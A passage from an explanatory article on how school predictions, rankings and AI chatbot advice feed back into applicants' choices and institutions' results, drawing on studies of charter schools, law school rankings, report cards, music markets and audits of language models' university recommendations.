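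Schools also have easier ways to look unattractive than teaching badly. *Two-Sided Manipulation Games in Stable Matching Markets* (2025) mentions schools that raise certain fees or require uniforms to discourage students they consider undesirable. Such measures don't lower exam results, so they wouldn't change predictions based on those results. They would affect what applicants observe for themselves, so they would work best when applicants have little trust in the predictions.

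### Changing the data or the money

A system is interaction-proof if nothing a school does now can change later recommendations. Ionescu and colleagues give as examples a system that bases recommendations only on features such as a school's location and subjects, and one that uses only results from before the software was announced. Neither system can reflect real changes at a school. Under the second, School B from the earlier example would keep its poor prediction from the year its building opened late, however well it taught afterwards.

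Adding noise to the predictions reduces what schools gain from attacks, but it also gives applicants worse advice, and larger attacks might still succeed. A designer would have to find a level of noise that discourages schools from attacking without making the predictions useless. Ionescu and colleagues expect this to be difficult in practice.

Using more past students for each prediction is probably a better way to weaken small attacks. If the predictor averages ten students per school, one bad result moves the prediction by only a tenth as much, and the school has to treat many students worse before its ranking changes. Its results worsen immediately, but the benefit comes later. This doesn't help against a school that is able to wait, because a full set of worse results eventually produces the same gap.

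Grants can remove a school's motive to attack. In the 2023 model, a costly student who gets full help is worth 0.25 to the school and a cheap one is worth 1. A grant of 0.75 for each costly student would make them equally valuable, so no attack would benefit the school. A grant of 0.5 would stop full attacks at δ = 0.9 under full trust, but attacks of up to about 69% would still benefit the school. Ionescu and colleagues suggest reallocating funds along these lines because they think attacks would be difficult or impossible to detect and punish.

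The cost of educating a student varies far more in practice than in the model, which has only two types. If the grant depends on a label such as "special needs", schools still have a reason to avoid the most expensive students with that label. Reimbursing actual costs solves this problem but encourages schools to classify more students as needing help.

### What schools and hospitals have done

The best evidence that schools discourage costly applicants comes from an experiment with fictional parents. For *Education for All?*, Bergman and McFarlin (2020) posed as parents and emailed 6,452 US schools that families could choose, including charter schools, to ask whether any student could apply and how. Some emails also included a randomly assigned sentence about the child.

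Schools answered 53% of the emails that said nothing about the child's behaviour, needs or school record. The response rate was 7 percentage points lower if the parent mentioned poor behaviour, 5 points lower if the child needed teaching in a separate classroom, and 2 points lower if the child had bad grades. Mentioning good grades and attendance made no difference, perhaps because schools didn't believe the parent. Schools with high value added ignored emails about children who seemed harder to teach about as often as other schools did.

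Charter schools were 7 percentage points less likely to answer emails about a child with special needs than emails about other children, while traditional public schools showed no gap. Cost is a likely reason. Bergman and McFarlin cite estimates that a child with special needs costs 2.3 to 2.5 times as much to educate as other children on average, and that severe disabilities can cost more than ten times as much. In states that reimburse a large share of the actual costs, charter schools answered both kinds of email equally often. The researchers treat this comparison as suggestive, because those states may differ in other ways.

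This supports the motive in the model and the remedy of paying for costly students. Charter schools usually have to hold a lottery if too many students apply, so they face the restriction that makes attacks attractive. But they ignored emails instead, which takes no effort and doesn't affect their results, while an attack lowers the results of their current students. A school that can discourage families before they apply has little need to manipulate predictions. The incentive to attack might grow if a city moved all applications and information to one website, because unanswered emails would then matter less.

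The study didn't measure how many families gave up, and it tested only one kind of special need. Bergman and McFarlin recommend regular audits, and some education agencies already phone charter schools with questions about eligibility. Calls like these wouldn't show how a school treats pupils after they enroll, because an auditor can pose as a parent but can't place an invented pupil in a class for a year.

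In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on hospitals' results in heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data on elderly patients to study the effects. Hospitals in the two states performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments, which the report cards didn't count. Patients were also better matched to hospitals than before. But overall, Dranove and colleagues found that, at least in the short run, spending rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

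Here, too, the people who were hardest to help lost most, but the mechanism was nearly the opposite of an attack. The hospitals avoided difficult patients to protect their record, whereas a school that attacks damages its record with one group to avoid that group later. Which strategy benefits a school more depends largely on what applicants see. If they see one overall score, poor results for costly students also put off everyone else, so the school has a reason to keep such students out from the start. If each applicant sees a personal prediction, the school can look bad to costly applicants and still look good to the rest.

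Personal predictions reduce the pressure on schools to reject students who might hurt their record, but they also make neglecting admitted students less damaging to a school's reputation. Publishing both kinds of result would make neglect more damaging, because everyone could see the school's average fall. It would also restore part of the incentive that the hospitals had to turn people away.

There is some evidence that people perform badly on purpose to avoid unwanted work. Bailey cites a study by Becker and Martin in which 162 respondents described how people at work had tried to look bad, for instance by working below their abilities. The reported motives included avoiding transfers, promotions and particular colleagues. He also notes that doctors in the US rank hospital training programmes partly by their impressions on interview day, so programmes could deliberately put some of them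 off, but there is no proof that they do.

Neither the school audit nor the hospital study observed an institution making results worse to change later predictions. A district could look for this by comparing the results of costly students before and after it introduces personal predictions. A drop that affected only these students, at schools with more applicants than places, would fit the model. The comparison would be more convincing if the district introduced the predictions in some areas first, and if the drop were smaller where schools recover the cost of extra help.

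## What ratings, rankings and AI advice have done to real choices

Magazines have ranked US colleges and law schools for decades. A ranking gives every reader the same list, so it works like a shared prediction rather than a personal one. If the feedback loop exists outside the models, a school's published rank should change where people apply, their choices should change the school's results, and those results should change the next ranking. Most studies test only one of these links.

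### Applications follow the printed rank

The best-known US college ranking comes from the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) used natural experiments in how the magazine presented colleges. When it printed explicit ranks, a college that moved up one place got about 1% more applications. When it listed colleges alphabetically, rank had no effect on applications, even though the magazine still gave readers data on quality and explained how to calculate the ranks.

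The formal models treat trust (θ) as a property of the applicant. Here, trust depended heavily on page layout, so the publisher could change it for all readers at once.

Applicants respond even to which page of a ranking a college appears on. In its printed guides, U.S. News put the top 50 colleges on the first page. Hickman and co-authors estimate that applications drop by 2% to 6% when a college slips out of the top 50, and they found no matching drop in quality at that point. This is good evidence for the first link because the colleges on either side of the cutoff are similar. The pattern also resembles the 2023 model by Ionescu and colleagues, in which a tiny difference in results can reverse the recommended ranking.

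More applications let a college choose stronger students. Randall Reback and a colleague found that ratings and rankings can affect the number of applications a college receives and the academic strength of its entering class, according to the American Educational Research Association's announcement, *Study: University Rankings Influence Number and Competitiveness of Applicants* (2014). They also affect how many applications the college's competitors receive. These findings don't show that students learn more at a college that has risen in the rankings.

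### One full turn of the loop at US law schools

The most complete test is Sauder and Lancaster's *Do Rankings Matter?* (2006), which combined the U.S. News law school rankings with each school's admissions data from 1996 to 2003. In those years the magazine ranked the top 50 schools numerically and sorted the other 130 or so into three lower tiers.

The ranking formula based 40% of a school's score on reputation surveys, 25% on selectivity, 20% on graduates' employment and 15% on faculty resources. But Sauder and Lancaster cite an analysis by Klein and Hamilton that found that the entering class's median score on the LSAT, the law school admission test, explained 90% of the differences in rank. Like the raw school averages in Boston, the ranking largely measured who enrolled.

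The U.S. News ranking also exaggerated small differences between schools. Scores followed a bell curve, with most schools bunched near the middle, which is where U.S. News drew the boundaries between its upper tiers. In a typical year, 68% of the top 50 schools changed rank, mostly because of score changes too small to be statistically significant.

These random moves make it easier to see the effect of a school's rank. Sauder and Lancaster compared each school with itself in other years, which removes lasting differences between schools, such as location or a famous tax programme. The table scales their estimates up to a ten-place rise within the top 50.

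| What changes | After a ten-place rise |
|---|---|
| Number of applications | About 186 more |
| Share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more | 1.3 points higher |
| Share of applicants admitted | 2 points lower |
| Share of admitted students who enrol | 1.8 points higher |

Sauder and Lancaster then tested whether applicants' decisions predicted a school's next ranking. Of the measures they examined, only the share of applicants with high LSAT scores clearly did. Each additional percentage point was associated with a ranking about half a place better (0.47), after accounting for the school's previous rank.

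Multiplied together, the two estimates imply that a ten-place rise brings 1.3 points more high-scoring applicants, who then raise the school by another 0.6 places. Each round of feedback through this path therefore adds only about 6% of the change that started it. In the retraining formula, where b is the strength of the feedback, differences grow without limit only when b is above 1, and here b is about 0.06.

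This figure could be too low because it leaves out effects that don't come through applicants, such as employers who stop visiting a school after its rank falls. It could also be too high, because the second estimate compares different schools and so may partly reflect lasting advantages that attract strong applicants and also improve the rank.

Law school administrators described much stronger effects. One whose school had fallen from the second tier to the third told interviewers that students and employers both asked why they should choose a third-tier school, and called it "a vicious cycle". Changing tiers may well have a larger effect than moving a single place in the rankings. When the University of Akron moved up from the fourth tier to the third, its applications rose by 8% the next year, compared with 5% on average at schools that stayed in the fourth tier. It also admitted a smaller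 share of applicants, 43% instead of 48%. But the difference in application growth amounts to about 30 people, and a single school is weak evidence.

Reputation slowed the feedback loop because it was the largest component of the law school ranking and the one that responded least to changes in rank. Sauder and Lancaster cite work by Schmalbeck, who found that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation score in the following year's survey.

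More recent evidence suggests that law applicants pay little attention to changes in rank. Frye and Ryan's *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings* examines whether a school that rises in the ranking enrols a class with better grades and LSAT scores the next year (Bloomberg Government, *U.S. News Law School Rankings Aren’t Useful Anymore to Applicants*, 2024). Across 197 schools over a decade, changes in rank and changes in the next class's strength were at best very weakly correlated, and the correlation was often slightly negative (Tipping the Scales, *Law School Rankings Have Little Impact on Applicants’ Choices, Study Finds*).

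Frye and Ryan conclude that law schools can safely ignore the ranking, which may go too far. By Sauder and Lancaster's estimates, a school that rises three places gets 0.4 percentage points more high-scoring applicants, which would be almost impossible to detect in one year's class. A school that falls can protect its median LSAT score with larger scholarships. The two studies are consistent if the effect of each place is small and schools work to offset it. They are harder to reconcile with the vicious cycle the administrator described.

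A school's overall rank may matter more than yearly changes in it. A study quoted in Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022) ranked law schools by where admitted applicants chose to go. Applicants strongly preferred Yale, Stanford and Harvard, and to a lesser extent the other top-20 schools. Below the very top, the researchers couldn't rule out that schools adjacent in the ranking were equally popular. Henderson and Morriss, in *Student Quality as Measured by LSAT Scores*, found that a school's starting position strongly predicted how its median LSAT score changed between 1993 and 2004. A feedback loop would produce this pattern, but so would any lasting advantage, such as a location near large law firms.

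Law schools still act as if rank matters. Yale, Harvard and several other elite schools stopped giving U.S. News their data in 2022, but Above the Law's *U.S. News Rankings Lose Prestige, Retain Iron Grip on Legal Academia's Soul* (2026) reports that most schools still take part. In earlier interviews, deans also described spending more on advertising and shifting scholarship money from students with financial need to those with high scores. So a ranking can change how a school spends its money even if few applicants would notice a change in the school's rank.

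### School ratings and where families live

Parents of younger children often choose a school by choosing where to live. GreatSchools, a US website, rates individual schools, and its ratings reached different parts of the country at different times between 2006 and 2015. Hasan and Kumar (2019) used this staggered spread in *Digitization and Divergence* and found that, after the ratings arrived, communities grew apart faster in house prices, incomes, education and racial composition. They argue that this happened because richer and better-educated families were better able to act on the information.

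As in the tutoring example, one group of families follows the prediction more than another, but here it happens on a national scale. House prices widen the difference because a family needs money as well as trust to act on a rating. Unlike a lottery, the housing market reserves no places for families who can't pay.

The study supports the first link and part of the second, since families who move change who attends a school. If a school's rating depends mainly on average test scores, better-off newcomers should raise it, but Hasan and Kumar's main results concern neighbourhoods and don't measure this effect on ratings.

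In *The "Good" Schools*, Houston and Henig (2023) tested whether a better measure would weaken the loop, using a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of US parents and caretakers. Each participant chose among three real elementary schools from the same district. Some saw average achievement, some saw score growth, and some saw both. Growth scores alone led participants to choose in ways that would reduce segregation, but the effect was no longer clear among those who also saw average achievement.

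That is a problem for publishing growth scores as a reform, because states that do so generally keep the old averages alongside them. The experiment used hypothetical choices, so it covers only the first link in the loop, and it leaves out moving costs and friends' opinions. Still, its results are consistent with the evidence from New York and Romania that families care about more than a school's effectiveness. A website that showed value added next to raw scores would probably leave much of the sorting in place.

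### Report cards that improved schools in Pakistan

Publishing test scores can also help pupils. *Report Cards* (Andrabi, Das and Khwaja, 2017) describes an experiment in 112 villages in Punjab, Pakistan, where many villages have several public and private schools within walking distance. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, the researchers gave families report cards with their own child's test scores and the average scores of the local schools.

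Test scores in these villages rose by 0.11 standard deviations compared with the other half. Private school fees fell by 17%, and primary enrolment rose by 4.5%. Scores rose mainly because schools improved, and much less because children changed schools. Private schools with low initial scores tended to raise them, while those with high initial scores tended to cut their fees.

School B in the earlier illustration could not recover this way, because it already taught as well as A and had few new students whose results could show it. A weak village school could improve its teaching, and it still had pupils whose results could show the improvement. Its owner also had reason to expect parents to leave if nothing changed.

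The threat of losing pupils helps only if a school wants to keep them. In the model by Ionescu and colleagues, a school withholds help because some students cost it more than others. A private school that charges fees, by contrast, gains from almost every child who stays. The report cards also gave one average for the whole school, so all families saw the same result.

The experiment randomised whole villages, so families without report cards weren't affected by the choices of neighbours who had them. It shows that publishing report cards can raise results, but not what happens after many rounds, when the better schools have filled up and the remaining differences are smaller.

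### False popularity in a music market

School researchers can't publish a false ranking to test whether it becomes true, but two sociologists, Salganik and Watts, ran such a test with songs. In their first experiment, reported with Dodds in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, 14,341 participants could download songs by unknown bands, either with or without seeing what earlier participants had chosen. When people saw more of each other's choices, the successful songs became more successful, and which songs would succeed became harder to predict. However, the best songs rarely did badly.

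Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the popularity figures so that songs with many downloads appeared unpopular, and vice versa. They followed the choices of 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the market did not settle on the inverted order. The false figures also weakened the relationship between a song's appeal and its success, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

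This study covers the whole cycle, since participants saw a published figure before choosing and their choices became the next figure. But the only results were downloads, and being popular didn't make a song better the way extra money or stronger classmates might improve a school.

In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, Van de Rijt describes how a better option can recover when only a small minority has chosen it. Some people choose the best option regardless of its popularity, which gives others a reason to choose it too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of listeners always pick the better of two songs and the other 70% copy a randomly chosen listener from the previous round. If the better song starts with a 10% share, it gets 37% in the next round, then 56%, then 69%. If the 70% instead all pick whichever song is currently ahead, the better song stays behind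 at 30% in every round.

Copying a random listener is like responding to download counts, which change gradually as a song recovers, while picking the leader is like following a ranking that shows only the order. A school website that publishes how close two schools' figures are, and how many students each figure is based on, therefore gives a wrongly placed school a better chance of recovering than a plain list does.

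Listeners could play a song before deciding instead of relying on the chart, but applicants can't try a degree first, so the music market probably makes recovery look easier than it is for schools. A song's position on the screen may also have affected listeners' choices. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, a 2021 study in the same tradition, notes that the original experiment didn't separate this effect from that of popularity.

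Popularity can also change what people produce. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), 1,008 participants each looked at a collection of up to 12 small black-and-white images, chose one to modify and added their version to the collection. Some could see how often earlier participants had picked each image. As the title indicates, this feedback limited innovation. Schools could similarly respond to a ranking by copying popular programmes instead of trying new ones, although modifying a small image is very different from running a school.

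### Students who ask a chatbot

The consulting company EAB surveyed 5,095 US high school students in October and November 2025. In EAB's *How Students View and Use AI in College Search* (2026), 46% said they had used AI tools to gather information about colleges, up from 26% in spring 2025. In the same survey, 34% said that researching with AI had increased their interest in a college, and 18% had removed a college from their list because of what they found.

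Students' stated trust was much lower. Only 7% named AI tools among their one or two most trusted sources, up from 3% in the spring. When asked how they felt about using AI, 37% chose "skeptical", the most common answer. Most said they trusted AI-generated information only "somewhat".

A chatbot can influence even applicants who have little trust in it, because it can determine which colleges they look at in the first place. The formula for combining a prediction with an applicant's own observation doesn't cover this effect, since it applies to an applicant who already has both schools in mind. Of the students who used AI in their search, 62% used it to find colleges that suited them and 48% to discover unfamiliar ones. An applicant may check every fact about the colleges a chatbot lists and still never learn about the ones it left out.

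When a student drops a college because of a wrong answer, the later record also lacks the result that would have contradicted that answer, because the student never enrols there. Discovery can have the opposite effect by bringing students to colleges whose records include too few applicants like them. The survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

The figures need some caution because they are students' own accounts, and some students would have dropped the same college after reading its website. EAB also has a commercial interest in showing that AI matters, since it sells colleges help with staying visible in AI search. In Prothero (2026), *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?*, EAB's Madeleine Rhyneer warns that students could be harmed if they give AI advice more weight than advice from family, counsellors or teachers. She also points out that many students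 don't have a counsellor with time to help them, and without a chatbot those students may get no advice at all.

A general chatbot also differs from the predictors in the earlier sections because it usually has no table of past students and their results. It relies on text, including rankings, news and student forums, so the feedback loop still exists but runs through what people write about a college. EAB says that much of what students see in AI search comes directly from colleges' websites, so a college can change the advice by rewriting its pages, which is far easier than changing its results.

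### Which universities the models recommend

*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested which universities language models recommend to different students. The researchers invented 360 student profiles covering 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. For each profile, they asked each model to name three universities with master's programmes where the student had a good chance of acceptance, and they repeated the question ten times.

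The researchers tested three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States or the United Kingdom. Gemma's answers to the basic question included only 96 different universities in total, Mistral's 229 and Llama's 481. The world ranking used for comparison lists 1,503.

Even the model with the longest list clearly favoured some universities. In a separate test, the question mentioned only the student's nationality. The researchers report each model's most frequent answer for students from the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Nigeria, India and Cuba. Llama's was the University of Edinburgh for all six countries. Gemma's was Oxford for five and the University of Chicago for Americans. Mistral's varied more, and included Berkeley for Cubans and Manchester for Nigerians.

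When asked for regionally accessible universities, Gemma and Mistral named more universities than before, but Llama's total fell to 382. The recommendations also depended on the student's economic class. The universities Mistral suggested for low-class students had an average reputation score 41% lower than those it suggested for high-class students. Some of this gap could be sensible if cheaper universities rank lower, but the question didn't include grades, and a poor student with excellent grades might get a scholarship at a famous university.

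These models date from 2024 and were small even then. Shailya and colleagues warn that larger or closed models may behave differently, and current chatbots can also search the web. The audit therefore shows that a language model can concentrate its advice on a few universities, but not how much the chatbots students use today do so.

A test of newer models suggests that at least the income bias persists. In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek v3.2, act as school counsellors and rate students on four-point scales, such as one from joining the workforce to attending a good university. When the description gave only a student's background, the models' ratings on questions about plans after graduation were 0.59 points lower for low-income students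 than for "a student", and 0.39 points higher for affluent ones.

Across all groups, the average bias fell from 0.19 points with vague descriptions to 0.07 when the descriptions included figures such as grades and attendance. An applicant who types one short question is therefore likely to get more stereotyped advice than one who supplies a transcript. That gives students with experienced advisers another advantage, since they are more likely to know what to include. Adamczyk and colleagues didn't ask the models to name universities, so their study doesn't show whether newer models repeat the same ones.

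Language models could also influence what happens to graduates. In *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026) had four models score candidates for jobs, scholarships, loans and grants from 0 to 10. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. Candidates with identical credentials averaged 7.76 if they came from MIT and 7.46 if they came from the University of Guayaquil in Ecuador.

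A gap of 0.3 points is small compared with the 1.9 points for a publication in *Nature*, but it could decide between two nearly equal candidates. If employers screened applications with such models, graduates of famous universities would find jobs slightly more often, and their universities' employment figures would rise. A chatbot that then recommended these universities for their employment figures would be right, partly because the employers' software shared its bias. Nobody has measured this complete sequence, but each step needs only behaviour that these audits have found in some models.

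### When many applicants share one adviser

A chatbot can give millions of applicants the same mistaken advice in the same year. School counsellors also make mistakes and have favourites, but each advises relatively few students, and one may overrate school A while another overrates school B.

Suppose 1,000 applicants choose between schools A and B, and A is better for all of them. Forty per cent follow their adviser, and the rest split evenly. Each adviser has a 20% chance of recommending the wrong school.

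| Advice | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adviser for each applicant | About 620 | About 380 |
| One shared adviser, when right | 700 | 300 |
| One shared adviser, when wrong | 300 | 700 |

An average of 620 applicants choose A with either shared or separate advisers, so the shared adviser does exactly as well on average. But with separate advisers, about 80 applicants follow bad advice every year. With a shared adviser, 400 do in one year out of five and none do in the other four. If each school has 600 places, separate advice leaves about 20 applicants without their first choice, while shared advice leaves 100, whether it is right or wrong. New York's caps on recommendations are meant to prevent this congestion.

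When many applicants make the same mistake, it also affects the recorded results more. If a chatbot wrongly favours B over A, hundreds of extra students go to B at once, bringing it more money and attention, and A has fewer new students whose results could correct the mistake. If the next version is trained on text that describes B as the popular choice, it may keep recommending B.

Competition between chatbots would help if they made different mistakes. With five independent advisers that each serve a fifth of the applicants, the chance that all five are wrong in the same year is about 1 in 3,000. But companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. In the 2025 audit, all three models strongly favoured two countries but didn't share one favourite university.

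Trust in a chatbot can also change for everyone at once, whereas a counsellor who loses a family's confidence loses only that family. θ may shift across the country within weeks if the chatbot's maker puts college suggestions at the top of each answer, or if a news story exposes a serious error. The U.S. News experiments show how large an effect a change of format can have.

Several things limit how much AI advice concentrates applicants on the same institutions. Chatbots vary their answers, and applicants describe different interests and budgets, so they don't all see the same list. In EAB's survey, fewer than half used AI in their search, and most also had other sources. The concentration is probably greatest among students who ask short, similar questions and have nobody else to ask.

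No known study has followed chatbot advice through the whole feedback loop. EAB's survey goes only as far as the colleges on students' lists, and the audits only as far as the models' answers. When a new version of a model is released, researchers could ask it and the old version the same questions and find colleges that the new one recommends much more often. They could then compare those colleges' applications, enrolment and graduation rates with those of similar colleges that are recommended about as often as before. They would have to save the old version's answers before the company withdraws it, and then wait several years for the first students to graduate.
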